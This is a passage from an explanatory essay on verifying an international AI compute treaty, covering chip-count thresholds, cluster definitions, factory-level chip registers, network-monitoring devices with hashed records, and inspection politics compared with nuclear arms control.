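Silos from 1972 could still hold one missile each in 1979, but what a cluster of a given size can produce is much less stable. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the 16 chips their threshold allows could do as much after three years as 432 chips can today. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to lower the threshold to less than one H100. Sudden advances are even harder to plan for. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years' progress at once.

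A treaty could lower its threshold on a fixed schedule. If the specimen rule's limit of 10,000 chips were divided by three each year, it would fall to about 41 after five years. That is well below the size at which Scher and colleagues expect clusters to become quite difficult to find. The schedule would also add a great many ordinary businesses to the count.

The draft lets the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency, for 30 days, after which the United States or China could veto the change. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient, including work on distributed training and better AI chips. This ban goes much further than any nuclear counting rule and would be harder to verify than the threshold it is meant to protect. The coalition would have to interview researchers, track where some of them worked and rely on whistleblowers.

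Daley regards training computation as a useful near-term warning indicator but not "a permanent proxy", partly because models can gain new abilities after training by spending longer on a problem. A threshold that misses some dangerous models can still be worth having if its purpose is to warn governments of a rival's large projects, but each miss may be a disaster if the purpose is to prevent any dangerous model from existing.

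### Counting the chips and not the clusters

The specimen rule would not count two linked sites of 6,000 chips each if the link between them stayed below 1 MB a second. If the operator quietly sped up the link, the two sites would become one cluster, but outsiders would see no change in either building. Adding more sites makes the problem worse, because the count then depends on which sites are linked.

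Harack and colleagues write that governments could either spread chips out so that no site had many, or concentrate them in a few places where inspectors could watch them. Harack and colleagues doubt that tracking chip locations alone could prevent large training runs, since distributed training may become much more efficient. The draft takes the second approach, and would let the coalition order a country to use fewer sites if inspectors could not keep up.

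A national total would avoid the question of which chips form a cluster. Each country would count all its AI chips above a certain performance level, wherever they were, and attribute a fixed number of operations to each. Because AI chips come from few factories, the count could start there, as it did for mobile missiles under START I. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and their draft would track new chips from fabrication to installation.

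Counting chips at the factory would miss those sold before the treaty, and it could miss chips from the supply chain China is developing. It would also increase the overcount by including isolated chips that could never join a large training run. But it would be harder to evade by rearranging cables, and a government would have to divert chips before they reached the register to hide them.

### Checking the work itself

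Direct checks would let a treaty treat two identical clusters differently, depending on what they were doing. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one to record data passing between them and the other to measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once.

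*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, explains how devices on the network might work without revealing secrets. They would record the traffic and give the other government only a hash of it, a short string calculated from the data that changes if the data is altered. The operator would keep the records. Later the other government would pick some at random, and the operator would have to submit them to an isolated facility, which would check them against the hashes and report only whether they complied.

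New START's inspections followed much the same sequence, but computers could check far more samples. If one record in 10,000 showed prohibited work, 30,000 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such record. But that holds only for work the devices recorded, so inspectors would also have to check that no cable bypassed the devices.

Errors would be a constant problem, because a mismatch might mean that someone had cheated or that a stray particle had flipped a bit in memory. The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all would let cheats blame faulty equipment. The working draft recommends testing the equipment for typical errors beforehand and agreeing on how to investigate any others.

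Deciding how many checks are enough is partly political. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley recalls that neither side based its number on seismology. He expects a similar argument over AI, in which fear of spying leads governments to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and opponents use the doubt to demand more access. Presuming that large, fast-linked clusters can train would leave less to argue about, because the owner would disclose only the number of chips and the speed of their links.

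Whether a presumption is enough depends largely on what the treaty limits. A ceiling on each country's total capacity needs only a presumption and a reliable count of chips. A ban on large training runs that leaves commercial services alone needs either direct checks or fixed links that make such runs impractical. Rules about which models a company may deploy, or what customers may do with them, always need direct checks. According to the working draft, even a verified total of training operations would reveal little about whether a country was obeying such rules.

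Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make such rules credible without exposing anyone's secrets. The tools are not ready yet. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could evade both the on-chip and off-chip versions until much more research is done, although whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical inspections can often replace missing technology. Until the tools are ready, a government that would not admit inspectors could still accept the presumption, but it would have to count its commercial clusters as training-capable until it let someone check them.
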